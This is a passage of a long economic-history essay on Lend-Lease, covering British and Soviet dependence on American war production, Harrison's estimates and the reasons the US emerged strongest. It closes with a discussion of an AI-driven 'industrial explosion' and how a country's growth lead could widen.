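The sudden end of Lend-Lease did more harm to Britain's bargaining position. Keynes began negotiating after it had ended, with reserves that would last only a few months, so it was risky to hold out for a grant or a later date for convertibility. Britain was partly responsible. In March 1945 officials in London had considered raising the question of post-war aid, but decided to wait for fear of endangering the Stage II agreement. Stimson blamed a similar mistake in Washington, where officials had assumed Lend-Lease could pay for recovery and so had prepared nothing better.

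The Soviet Union lost little cargo because of the halt in May, since the ships resumed their voyages almost at once. But the halt convinced Soviet leaders that the new American government was using supplies to pressure them, and Hopkins had to spend part of his visit to Moscow trying to persuade Stalin otherwise.

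## How far Britain and the Soviet Union depended on American production

Britain and the Soviet Union no longer needed American supplies to avoid defeat when those supplies stopped in 1945. It is harder to judge how much they had needed the supplies earlier, because that depends on what each country would have done without them.

The simplest measure of dependence is the share of a country's weapons that came from American factories, but it does not show how easily the country could have replaced them. A country that stops receiving a fifth of its tanks may be able to build more by giving up something else, but if it stops receiving the machines that cut tank gears, it may be unable to build most of its tanks.

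How to measure aid to the Soviet Union became a political dispute after the war. According to Harrison (1996), in *The Alliance*, the Soviet side argued that the aid was small in cash and percentage terms. The donors replied that these totals were irrelevant because particular kinds of aid had been critical to the Soviet victory.

### Where the Commonwealth's weapons came from

*North American Supply* reprints Allen's figures for the munitions of the whole British Commonwealth. The American column below combines cash purchases and Lend-Lease.

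| Commonwealth munitions supply | Total, $ billion | United Kingdom, % | Canada, % | United States, % | Other Commonwealth, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 to December 1940 | 9.2 | 90.7 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 13.0 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 1942 | 19.9 | 72.6 | 8.6 | 16.9 | 1.9 |
| 1943 | 24.8 | 62.4 | 8.8 | 26.9 | 1.9 |
| 1944 | 24.7 | 61.2 | 8.9 | 28.7 | 1.2 |
| 1945 (first half) | 9.3 | 66.1 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
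| Total | 100.9 | 69.5 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 1.6 |

The American share rose late. By the end of 1941, American factories had supplied only 9 per cent of the munitions the Commonwealth had received since the war began. Harrison (1989), in *A Volume Index of the Total Munitions Output of the United Kingdom*, finds that British munitions output rose fourfold in the first 18 months of the war and peaked early in 1944 at more than six times its starting level. American weapons therefore mostly added to a growing British output.

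By 1944 Britain would have found American munitions very hard to do without. To replace that year's supply, British factories would have had to produce 47 per cent more (28.7 ÷ 61.2). Britain could not have found the workers, since it had already moved nearly everyone it could into the forces and war industries.

The result also depends on Allen's rate of $7 to the pound for British munitions. At about $4, close to the official rate, British output looks much smaller and the American share of the total rises from 21 to about 30 per cent. The $7 rate is better here because it comes closer to comparing quantities of weapons.

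These figures are also for the Commonwealth as a whole, not just Britain. Excluding ships that sailed under their own power, more than two-fifths of the Lend-Lease munitions went to other Commonwealth countries or to distant theatres of war, where British troops used some of them.

A broader measure puts the peak of British dependence early in the war rather than late. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, calculates net imports, the goods and services a country received from abroad minus those it sent. For Britain these equalled 17 per cent of national income in 1940, 14 per cent in 1941 and 9 per cent in 1944. The measure covers imports from every country, and includes food and raw materials as well as weapons. In 1940 Britain relied heavily on imports but got few finished weapons from the United States. Germany's net imports were also 17 per cent of its national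 income in 1942, though it took them from the countries it had conquered.

### What Britain could not easily replace

Machine tools are the clearest case of an import that mattered more than its price suggests. Britain planned to spend $124 million on American machine tools in the first year of war, little more than 1 per cent of the value of the munitions the Commonwealth received by the end of 1940. The Lend-Lease machine tools that Britain bought in 1945 had originally been worth about $166 million, or 0.6 per cent of all Lend-Lease aid to the United Kingdom.

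An imported lathe or milling machine could make weapons for the rest of the war, and in Allen's table those weapons count as British. According to *North American Supply*, imported machine tools affected how fast and how much British factories produced, and even which types of weapon they could make. Without them, Britain could have run its existing tools for longer hours or set more engineers to building new ones, but either course would have slowed the expansion of 1940 and 1941, when British factories were supplying more than four-fifths of the Commonwealth's munitions.

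Totals by value also hide shortages of particular weapons. Austin Robinson, an economist who compiled the British government's wartime index of munitions output, wrote in letters quoted by Harrison that it was always possible to raise total production by making more of "things that were not wanted". He thought a shortage of landing craft late in the war was more serious than some reduction in the bombing of Germany.

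Britain relied on the United States for many of its landing craft. Landing craft made up 36 per cent of the 8.2 million displacement tons of naval vessels built in American yards during the war, and 26 per cent of the 2.4 million tons built in British yards. That is about 3.0 million tons against 0.6 million, or nearly five to one. The ratio is approximate because the British figures put some of the larger landing ships in another category. The Americans also needed landing craft for the Pacific. An average for all aircraft would not show that the agreement of June 1942 left the Royal Air Force with almost no new American transport aircraft for six months.

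Problems with tyre supply lasted longer. In 1941 the Commonwealth asked the United States for two million giant tyres, but many piled up at the docks in 1942 because there were too few ships. In September 1943, when the Allies faced a shortage of six million truck tyres, the American official in charge of rubber suspended Lend-Lease production for the United Kingdom. A joint committee set up that November could recommend how to share out tyres but could not allocate them. Britain did not get enough for its most urgent needs until the US War Department took over the buying in January 1945.

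American food helped to free British workers for the armed forces and war industries. By 1943, according to Harrison, 45 per cent of Britain's working population was in the armed forces or in industries closely connected with the war, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Britain could not have spared so many people if it had needed to grow much more of its own food. Counts of imported weapons largely leave out this contribution.

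### Edgerton's case and his critics

The historian David Edgerton rejects the usual picture of a weak Britain rescued by America. In *Britain's War Machine* (2011) he describes a rich, technically advanced country supported by an empire and worldwide trade. A New Left Review essay on his work summarises his view of Lend-Lease as "a division of labour" that let the Allies make the most of their common resources. On this view, Churchill's requests for American weapons did not show that British industry was weak. A favourable review in Reviews in History adds his point that British money helped to build the American arms industry.

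Edgerton shows that Britain and France together produced 1,412 tanks in the first half of 1940, against 558 in Germany, and twice as many aircraft. Harrison's figures show that output per person in 1940 was about a quarter higher in Britain than in Germany. But American estimates that Harrison reprints put British production of combat munitions that year at $3.5 billion, against $6 billion in Germany. Britain was slightly ahead in 1941 and 1942, before Germany overtook it again.

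Moreira, who reviewed Edgerton's book for a history magazine, is only partly convinced. He thinks Edgerton tends to overlook Britain's "horrendous fiscal position" and never fully deals with the losses at sea. His first objection is sound, although Britain was short of dollars rather than money in general.

"Division of labour" therefore describes 1943 much better than the autumn of 1940. In 1943 Britain concentrated on warships and the United States on cargo ships. In the autumn of 1940 Britain, though a rich country, could not pay for the orders it wanted to place with the United States, the only supplier that had what it needed.

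The shipping objection is weaker when applied to production, since Weir found that the fall in import tonnage reduced Britain's military output by only a few percentage points. It is stronger when applied to Britain's survival, because the country had come to rely on American yards to replace its cargo ships, a specialisation that made the alliance more productive but increased British dependence.

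Britain could probably have defended its own islands in 1940 and 1941 without American weapons. It would have had much more trouble without American steel, machine tools and oil, and by early 1941 it could no longer pay for them in the quantities it wanted. It could not have fielded the forces it had in 1944 without American production.

### The "4 per cent" figure

For decades Soviet historians wrote that Allied aid had amounted to only 4 per cent of Soviet production. The figure comes from Nikolai Voznesensky, the wartime head of Soviet economic planning, who published it at the end of 1947. According to Harrison, Voznesensky had compared Allied deliveries of industrial goods with the output of Soviet state industry. He mentioned the growth of imports in 1942 and 1943 but did not make clear whether the figure covered those two years or the whole war. Later writers usually took it to mean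 that all Allied aid equalled 4 per cent of the output of the entire Soviet economy over the whole war.

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron pointed out three problems in 1948:

- Deliveries had not reached their peak in 1942 and 1943.
- The ruble was overvalued, which made imports look small. The official rate was 5.30 rubles to the dollar. By Harrison's estimate, a dollar's worth of American vehicles would have cost about 9 rubles to produce in the Soviet Union at 1937 costs, and a dollar's worth of weapons 8.4 rubles.
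- Soviet accounts counted some output twice. They included the steel that left a steelworks and then the full value of the tank that another factory made from it.

Harrison thinks the 4 per cent figure was probably not an outright lie, but that it gave a misleading idea of the volume of aid. British and American aid to the Soviet Union came to about $12 billion, which by coincidence was also roughly 4 per cent of the about $295 billion the two countries spent on the war between mid-1942 and mid-1945. The same goods were a much larger addition to the poorer Soviet economy.

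### Harrison's estimates

To avoid the exchange-rate problem, Harrison valued imports at what they would have cost to produce in the Soviet Union in 1937. He then added them to Soviet output to get the total resources available to the country. He has revised the results more than once. His best-known percentages are from a 1993 draft, and the lowest are from a chapter in *The USSR and Total War* (Harrison 2005).

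| Net imports to the Soviet Union, per cent | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of national income (1988) | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| Of gross domestic product (1993) | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| Of all available resources (1993) | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Addition to Soviet resources (2005) | about 5 | about 10 | about 10 |

The rows differ partly because some give imports as a percentage of output alone and others as a percentage of output plus imports, which gives a lower figure. The rest of the difference comes from Harrison's changes to his estimates. The 2005 figures are the safest to use, and in them aid in 1943 and 1944 is still more than twice the traditional figure of 4 per cent.

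The Soviet Union depended less on imports for its weapons than for some materials. Harrison estimates that imports made up at most a quarter of new aircraft at their peak in late 1943, and at most a fifth of new tanks in 1942. Soviet factories met the army's needs for guns and shells throughout the war.

When Lend-Lease ended, Soviet planners listed the goods they expected to run short of. In 1944 imports had equalled 81 per cent of Soviet output for molybdenum concentrate (used in hard steels), 40 per cent for lead, 29 per cent for tin, 58 per cent for animal fats and 33 per cent for meat products. The planners had picked out the worst cases, so these percentages are not typical of Soviet industry, but they show how an average of 10 per cent could include some goods the country would have struggled to find.

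### Soviet defence spending without imports

The 1993 draft also contains a counterfactual, an estimate of how much the Soviet government could have spent on defence without any net imports. All the amounts are in rubles at 1937 costs. For 1943 the calculation runs as follows:

1. The Soviet economy produced 162.4 billion rubles of goods and services and received another 25.5 billion in net imports. It therefore had 187.9 billion to use, of which 117.7 billion went on defence.
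2. Without imports, it would have had only 162.4 billion.
3. Harrison then needed to know how much of the lost 25.5 billion would have come out of defence. He looked at how the government had used extra resources when it had them. In 1943 and 1944 together, total resources were 78.6 billion higher than if they had stayed at the 1942 level, and defence spending was 38.3 billion higher. So about 49 per cent of the increase went to defence.
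4. Applying that share to the lost imports gives a cut of 12.4 billion (25.5 × 38.3 ÷ 78.6). Defence spending falls to 105.3 billion.

| Soviet defence spending, billion rubles | Actual | Without imports | Fall, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 101.3 | 93.4 | 8 |
| 1943 | 117.7 | 105.3 | 11 |
| 1944 | 123.1 | 109.7 | 11 |

The other 13.1 billion rubles of lost imports in 1943 would have come out of civilian uses. Harrison assumes consumption could not have fallen further, since people were already dying of hunger. Investment would therefore have dropped from 20.5 to 7.4 billion. The country needed nearly 12 billion a year to replace worn-out buildings and machines, so its factories and railways would have gone on deteriorating.

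The calculation assumes that the Soviet economy would have produced as much without aid as it did with it, which is very unlikely. A weaker army would have recovered farmland, mines and factories more slowly, or lost more of them. With less investment and more hunger, industry would have had fewer working machines and fewer workers. Output would have fallen, and defence spending with it. By the same 49 per cent rule, each 1 per cent fall in domestic output in 1943 would have cut defence spending by another 0.8 billion rubles. The estimate of 105.3 billion is therefore probably too high, and understates how much the aid mattered.

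The 49 per cent is uncertain because it comes from years when resources were growing. A government facing defeat might have let civilians suffer almost any hardship to protect the army, as Stalin's did in 1941. In 1943, defence would have lost only 5 billion rubles if investment had fallen to zero and consumption had stayed at its minimum, but 25.5 billion if defence had borne the whole loss. Defence spending could therefore have been anywhere from about 92 to 113 billion rubles, even before allowing for lower output.

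The revised import figures also make the effect smaller. If imports added only 10 per cent to Soviet output in 1943, the same method gives a fall in defence spending of about 8 billion rubles, or 7 per cent. Harrison presents his original numbers as an illustration, not a measurement. They are most useful for showing that the aid supported Soviet civilians and industry as well as the army. The Lend-Lease Act was meant only for the war effort, but with so many people in the army and the arms factories, keeping the rest of the population alive was part of that effort.

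### How close the Soviet economy came to collapse

The Soviet Union received much less aid in 1942 than in the next two years, but 1942 was when its economy came close to collapse. Output had fallen by about a third since 1940, and the economy was only about 70 per cent as large as Germany's. In his 2005 chapter, Harrison asks why it did not collapse as Russia's had in the First World War.

He explains it with a simple model. Each citizen can either work for the war effort or look after himself, by stealing food, deserting or preparing for life under the Germans. When few people cheat in these ways, there is plenty to steal and little risk of being caught, so some cheating is normal even in a country that is fighting well. As more people cheat, there is less to steal and more risk of punishment, which usually stops cheating from spreading. But when very many people have given up on the war,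 production is falling, defeat looks likely and the state can no longer punish everyone, so others have good reason to give up too. Past a certain point the war effort collapses, and near that point even a small change in resources can decide the outcome.

In 1941 and 1942 there were signs that the Soviet Union might collapse. Millions of encircled soldiers surrendered against orders, and some farmers secretly agreed how to divide up the collective fields when the Germans came. The Soviet government responded with executions and prison sentences. Hitler unintentionally helped it by offering ordinary Russians almost nothing for changing sides. Harrison argues that American aid made collapse less likely by leaving a little more for people who stayed loyal. He concludes that collapse was near, and "without Lend-Lease it would have been nearer". Khrushchev recalled that Stalin had told him several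 times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without Allied aid.

The model shows how an extra 5 per cent could have been decisive, but not that it was, because nobody can measure how far the Soviet Union was from the tipping point. Most of the American goods also came after 1942. Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, gives growing Allied aid as one of three reasons why the economy became more stable from the winter of 1942–43, along with the victory at Stalingrad and the beginning of a recovery in Soviet production.

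### Trucks, radios and food

Another argument for the importance of the aid is that it helped the Red Army carry out its later offensives. The National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* says that American support "enabled the victory" there. Khrushchev recalled that "without Spam we wouldn't have been able to feed our army", and asked his readers to imagine the advance from Stalingrad to Berlin without American trucks. Harrison's 1988 article likewise credits trucks, tractors and tinned food with giving the Red Army "decisive mobility".

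Soviet budget records, which Harrison found in the archives, show how much of the army's spending went on imported goods.

| Imports as a share of Soviet army spending, per cent | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Weapons, vehicles and other equipment | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Clothing and personal kit | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All spending, including pay | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Imported food was especially important to the Soviet army, making up a quarter of its food supply by value by 1944. Most of it was tinned or concentrated, so soldiers could carry several days' supply and did not have to wait for field kitchens. Without these imports, either soldiers or workers would have gone hungrier, and civilian rations might have fallen below what people needed to survive. In a famine, unlike in a normal year, the monetary value of food is a poor measure of its importance.

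The argument for the importance of trucks is that they were hard to replace. Railways could bring supplies only as far as the railhead, which an advancing army soon left behind. The main alternative was horses, which were slow and needed large amounts of fodder.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wagon carries 500 kg and its two horses together eat 20 kg of fodder a day and cover 30 km a day. If the wagon has to carry all the fodder, it can deliver 380 kg to troops 90 km away in a six-day round trip, or 63 kg a day. At 180 km, it can deliver 260 kg in twelve days, or 22 kg a day. Doubling the distance cuts daily deliveries by about two-thirds. Trucks use fuel too, but they travel so much faster that distance reduces their deliveries far less, so they were most valuable in the long advances of 1943 to 1945.

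The Soviet Union could not quickly have replaced the Lend-Lease trucks with its own. It had no spare capacity to mass-produce reliable vehicles, and Harrison notes that machinery was much more expensive there, relative to other goods, than in richer countries. The trucks' dollar price is therefore a poor guide to the resources the Soviet economy would have needed to replace them.

The evidence for radios is thinner. Harrison argues that portable radios and field telephones let commanders co-ordinate fast-moving units, and that the army would otherwise have relied more on despatch riders. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for how many sets the army received or could have made.

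He also criticises historians who treat each such item as something the Red Army could not have fought without. In his view, without trucks, radios and Spam it could still have moved, communicated and fed its soldiers, but it would have used more horses, dried fish and stale bread, and would have advanced more slowly, with worse co-ordination and hungrier soldiers.

The timing of deliveries supports this more moderate view. Two-thirds of the American trucks and jeeps were shipped after June 1943, and imported food was a negligible part of the army's supplies in 1942, so neither can explain how the Soviet Union survived its first eighteen months of war. Both probably did more for the later advance than their share of Soviet resources suggests. The claim that American aid "enabled the victory" goes too far if it means that the Red Army would otherwise have lost, but it is more reasonable if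 it means that the Red Army would not otherwise have reached Berlin by May 1945.

Harrison suggests that without aid the Soviet Union might have fought only to a stalemate, leaving the British and Americans to do much more of the fighting. Until January 1944 the Red Army faced at least 90 per cent of Germany's front-line ground forces. So although the Soviet Union depended on American trucks, the donors also depended on Soviet soldiers, whose contribution did not appear in the accounts. The economic historian Alan Milward made the same point about British crews in American tanks. If the United States could bill Britain for a tank, he argued, Britain could just as reasonably bill the United States for the men inside it.

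## Why the supplier came out of the war strongest

The United States owned most of the Allies' factories and came out of the war stronger than any other country. Owning the factories let the Americans decide who got the weapons and when supply stopped. But their economic lead owed more to the size of their prewar economy, its idle workers and machines, and their distance from the fighting. Britain's receiving weapons instead of the plants that made them is therefore at most part of the reason it fell behind.

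### Output before and after the war

The table below compares gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, in 1990 prices adjusted for differences in the cost of living. The 1950 figures, by the economist Angus Maddison, come from *Angus Maddison statistics of the ten largest economies by GDP (PPP)*. His *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* gives a world total of about $5.3 trillion for that year.

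According to Statista, US GDP in 1938 was just over $800 billion, more than double the Soviet figure. Britain's GDP, excluding the Dominions and colonies, was a little under $300 billion. The 1938 shares of world GDP are probably slightly too low because they use the 1940 world total of $4.5 trillion from loveMONEY's *The world's biggest economies the decade you were born*.

| | GDP 1938, $ billion | Share of world, % | GDP 1950, $ billion | Share of world, % |
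|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 18 | 1,456 | 27 |
| Soviet Union | under 400 | under 9 | 510 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | under 300 | 6 to 7 | 348 | 7 |

The American economy was already nearly three times the size of Britain's in 1938, a recession year in the United States, and more than four times the size by 1950. Its lead over the Soviet Union grew from about two to one to nearly three to one. Britain kept roughly the same share of world output because countries such as Germany had done worse. The American lead was larger in industry alone, where the United States accounted for roughly 45 per cent of world production in 1948.

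### Factories that stayed in America

The American government spent $15.9 billion on expanding industrial plant during the war, including $7 billion for new factories that it owned and private firms ran (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024, *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*). Field (2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*) estimates that government-owned plant added 50 per cent to private manufacturing capital in 1944 and still added 32 per cent in 1948.

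Some of these plants had long working lives. Ford built a $95 million bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, which General Motors later bought and ran until 2010. But the government rarely got its money back. The 18 large plants it had sold by early 1947 brought in about 40 per cent of their construction cost, partly because they were too big for peacetime and needed expensive changes.

Garin and Rothbaum compare counties where the government built a large plant with similar counties where it did not. Families in counties with a plant earned 5 to 10 per cent more over the next forty years. This does not show how much the whole country gained, since firms might have created the same jobs elsewhere.

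### What American firms learned

American firms became much better at making weapons as they made more of them. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2021) found that a 1 per cent rise in demand raised productivity in aircraft plants by 0.2 per cent, and that firms learned mainly in plants already short of capacity. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) attributes falling costs about equally to production experience and to technical progress that did not depend on it. The economist Robert Gordon has argued that wartime mobilisation laid the foundations for American growth after the war.

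Field accepts that firms learned a great deal, but argues that most of it applied to products they soon stopped making. His example is two heavy bombers, the B-24 and its successor, the B-29. Unit costs fall while a factory makes B-24s, jump when it retools for B-29s, and then begin to fall again. Productivity seems to be rising almost all the time, yet it may be no higher at the end. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and nobody can say exactly how much of the difference paid for a better aircraft.

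To avoid having to price weapons, Field compares 1941 with 1948, when factories mostly made civilian goods. He measures total factor productivity, the output manufacturers got from given amounts of labour and capital. It rose by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4 per cent a year, or about 9 per cent in total by 1948. Manufacturing capital grew by about 60 per cent in those seven years, but output per hour hardly grew at all. This is evidence against lasting gains from either the new plant or the learning.

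Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, considers atomic energy perhaps the most important exception, and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949. He also suggests that success in war production made American engineers and managers more willing to try new things, though his evidence is little more than his own father's career as a rubber chemist. The synthetic rubber the government chose for wartime tyres is still widely used, but German chemists had developed it in the late 1920s.

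Field's evidence seems strong enough to reject the idea that making weapons put American industry on a path of faster growth. But it does not show that the wartime plants were worthless, and they certainly mattered for military power during the war.

### Gold, debts and bases

Most of the gold the United States gained from Britain came before Lend-Lease. Between September 1939 and December 1940, Britain and the Commonwealth outside Canada paid the United States nearly $2.8 billion in gold and dollars for goods and services. Lend-Lease then largely replaced these payments with gifts, and Britain owed little for them under the final settlement. The 1946 loan left Britain with a large debt to the United States, but Britain received the loan money in return.

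These payments probably weakened Britain more than they strengthened the United States. Britain lost most of the reserves it needed to pay for food and materials after the war. The $2.8 billion was less than the American government later spent on Lend-Lease in four months, on average.

The Americans also gained military bases. In September 1940, six months before the Lend-Lease Act, the destroyer deal gave them 99-year leases on sites in British territories from Newfoundland to the Caribbean. Allies later provided $1.2 billion worth of airfields, barracks and other installations as reciprocal aid. Many of these were used only during the war, and the Americans got their largest post-war bases, in Germany and Japan, by defeating and occupying those countries.

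### Influence at Bretton Woods

In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to plan the post-war monetary system. They founded the International Monetary Fund, which would lend to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which would lend for reconstruction and development. Members were to keep their exchange rates stable. The dollar became the system's main currency because the United States would sell gold to other governments at $35 an ounce.

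Votes in the Fund depended mainly on how much each member subscribed, and the United States subscribed about twice as much as Britain. Keynes had wanted a larger fund that would also press countries with persistent trade surpluses to adjust. The Americans, who expected to have such a surplus, got a smaller fund that put most of the pressure on borrowers.

The United States had dollars, much of the world's gold, and undamaged industry making goods that nearly every other country needed. These would have given it great influence over postwar economic negotiations even without Lend-Lease. Lend-Lease added to that influence because the British had already promised, in Article VII of their Lend-Lease agreement, to discuss trade, and they could not risk a quarrel with their main supplier.

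### Idle capacity and a homeland at peace

In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), Field attributes American dominance in 1948 less to experience making war goods than to what the economy could already produce in 1941. In 1939 and 1940 it was producing well below that level. By Rockoff's figures, unemployment fell from 10.9 per cent in May 1940 to 1.5 per cent in August 1945.

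Harrison gives output in the three main Allied countries as index numbers. Each country has its own base year, so the columns show how each economy changed but not which was larger.

| Real national output | United States (1939 = 100) | United Kingdom (1938 = 100) | Soviet Union (1937 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 108 | 120 | 117 |
| 1941 | 125 | 127 | 94 |
| 1942 | 137 | 128 | 66 |
| 1943 | 149 | 131 | 77 |
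| 1944 | 152 | 124 | 93 |

Nearly half of the increase in American output came by 1941, when the United States had done barely 5 per cent of its wartime defence spending. Weapons orders account for much of this early growth, because defence rose from about 2 to 14 per cent of national income, but the economy could meet them largely by putting idle people and machines to work. Growth covered about two-thirds of the increase in American war spending, and just over half of the increase in Britain's. Americans also consumed more in every year of the war than they had in 1940. The Soviet Union had no idle workers or factories to draw on before the invasion, and it then lost more than two-fifths of its output in two years.

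Safety from invasion mattered as much as spare capacity. By Harrison's figures, Germany made $17 billion worth of combat munitions in 1944, more than the Soviet Union ($16 billion) or Britain ($11 billion), and second only to the United States ($42 billion). A year later Germany was in ruins and under foreign occupation, and Japan and much of Europe were in a similar condition. Field, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), contrasts them with an America that seemed relatively unscathed, and adds that Britain had sold much of its remaining overseas wealth to pay for the war.

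### What Lend-Lease added to American rearmament

Most of the factories would have existed without Lend-Lease. The Commonwealth received about 12 per cent of American munitions, including those it bought for cash, and the Soviet Union received perhaps another 3 per cent. The rest went mainly to American forces. At its height Lend-Lease took up to 6 per cent of American national income. The programme spent $634 million on factories inside the United States, only 4 per cent of the government's wartime spending on plant.

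Allied orders affected the timing of American production more than its scale. Before Lend-Lease, British and French cash orders brought peak aircraft production forward, perhaps by a year. The Lend-Lease appropriations of 1941 then kept some production lines busy until the American services had money for their own orders. This early start probably explains little of the American economy's size advantage in 1950.

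Lend-Lease helped the United States far more by keeping its allies fighting than by keeping its factories busy. If Britain or the Soviet Union had made peace, the Americans would have needed a much larger army and would probably have lost many more soldiers. They would also have needed more weapons of their own, so the factories might have been just as busy.

### Who supplied equipment and who did the fighting

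Harrison describes the alliance as a division of labour based on what each country had most of. The United States was rich in capital and specialised in weapons, machinery, fuel and processed food. The Soviet Union was much poorer and specialised in fighting, which took far more people. Britain was in between, sending weapons to the Soviet Union and receiving food and machinery from the United States.

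His figures for national income and war deaths fit this account, as do his figures for weapons production per member of the armed forces.

| | GDP per head, 1940 (1980 dollars) | War deaths, % of pre-war population | Munitions produced per member of the armed forces, 1943 (1944 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1,440 | 15 | 1,300 |
| Germany | 3,190 | 9 | 1,200 |
| United Kingdom | 3,980 | 0.7 | 2,300 |
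| United States | 4,970 | 0.2 | 4,200 |

The Soviet Union lost a share of its population about 75 times as large as the United States did. Truman admitted that Lend-Lease was meant to save American lives, since every Russian, British or Australian soldier who fought with American equipment reduced the danger to young Americans. Harrison suspects that the accounts of aid left out the recipients' fighting partly because nobody wanted to put a price on soldiers' lives and compare it with the price of trucks.

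The pattern does not show that aid caused the unequal losses. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, while the sea protected Britain and the United States. The Red Army was also doing most of the fighting on land well before large amounts of aid arrived. Harrison points out that Japan and Italy were poorer than Germany but lost smaller shares of their populations.

He also thinks the arrangement helped both sides, though each resented it. The Western Allies disliked Soviet dependence and the lack of official thanks, while the Russians disliked that richer countries used their wealth to help Russians "kill and be killed".

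### How the Soviet Union became a superpower

The Soviet Union's rise is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that power went to the supplier. The country received American aid and suffered the worst losses of any major Ally, yet it became the only rival to the United States, though its economy in 1950 was only about a third the size of America's.

Part of the reason is that the Soviet Union had its own arms factories. American and British weapons added to Soviet production but never replaced it, and Soviet factories could continue making tanks, guns and aircraft after aid ended. The state could also direct an unusually large part of the economy to the military, a burden few governments could have imposed on such a poor population. In 1943 it used resources, including imports, equal to 76 per cent of national income for the war, compared with 47 per cent in the United States.

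Territory also mattered. The Soviet Union was large enough to lose its western regions and keep producing in the east. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, describes it as the exception among poor countries, whose economies tended to disintegrate under massive attack. By 1945 the Red Army occupied most of eastern Europe and a large part of Germany, and American trucks and food had helped it get there. Aid therefore increased Soviet power most where Soviet troops could stay after the war.

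The Soviet government also gained machinery from the territory it controlled. Harrison cites an estimate that Lend-Lease and post-war reparations together provided two-fifths of Soviet investment in metal-cutting machine tools between 1941 and 1950. Soviet budget records list 82.7 billion rubles from Lend-Lease up to the end of 1945. They also list 2.3 billion from reparations and 23.4 billion of "special revenues", which Harrison thinks may have come from property seized in occupied Germany.

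Britain received much more aid than the Soviet Union and lost far fewer people, but it depended on imports that it could no longer pay for. Soviet foreign trade, by contrast, had been no more than 0.5 per cent of national income in 1937. When the Americans failed to answer the last Soviet request for a loan, the Soviet government could manage without one by keeping its people poor.

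## Whether an AI leader could leave its industrial buildout to partners

America's war factories made weapons, but very few could build another factory. If robot factories could, owning them would matter more than owning factories did in 1945, so a country that led in AI would take a bigger risk by leaving robot factories to its partners.

### The industrial explosion

Today a country gains little from extra factories if it has nobody to work in them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do, could remove this limit by controlling robots that replace human workers. Factories could then make the robots needed to build and run more factories. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

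Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, expect three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them. Output might rise about tenfold.
2. Robots take over the physical work, including the work of making robots. Their number might at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.
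3. Very small machines, or nanotechnology, build larger objects. Doubling might take only days or weeks.

The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three guesses. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs. The figure for nanotechnology is even more speculative. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, but this does not show that anyone could design machines that multiply as fast.

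Davidson and Hadshar estimate the one-year doubling time in two ways. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they used, so they would need about two years to reproduce their own capital. AI might make the same factories two to four times as productive. By the second method, a $100,000 humanoid robot working day and night could do manual work worth about $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to roughly a year, mainly because the robots would need new factories.

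Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar result from much more detailed data. He uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. He assumes that AGI can control the robots, but that nobody invents anything new or improves on 2017 production methods.

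| Binder's assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| The economy reinvests everything it makes | About 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| The economy reinvests only half | 20 months |
| It stops burning fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| It starts from today's factories, with few robots | Several years for the first doubling |

Binder points out that with yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production. If output took 20 months to double, the same head start would mean only 2.3 times as much. Both figures assume the countries start with equal industries. A rival with four times as many factories could begin two years later and still match the leader's production, so existing factories might determine who leads.

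Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and a common objection is that some jobs will still need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This is a good answer if workers can move and retrain. The larger uncertainty is whether AI will control robots well enough to do the other nineteen tasks. The input-output tables do not resolve this, because they record only what industries need.

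### How a lead could widen

A country could leave the rest of the world behind simply by growing faster, without attacking anyone. Davidson explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), using the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant. The formula implies a growth rate of *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Under ordinary exponential growth, both economies would grow at the same rate and the ratio of their outputs would never change.

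Suppose two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, do not trade with each other, and *k* is 0.001 for both. After ten years the larger bloc produces 60 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 150, and the smaller one produces 40 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 67.

| Years | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86 |

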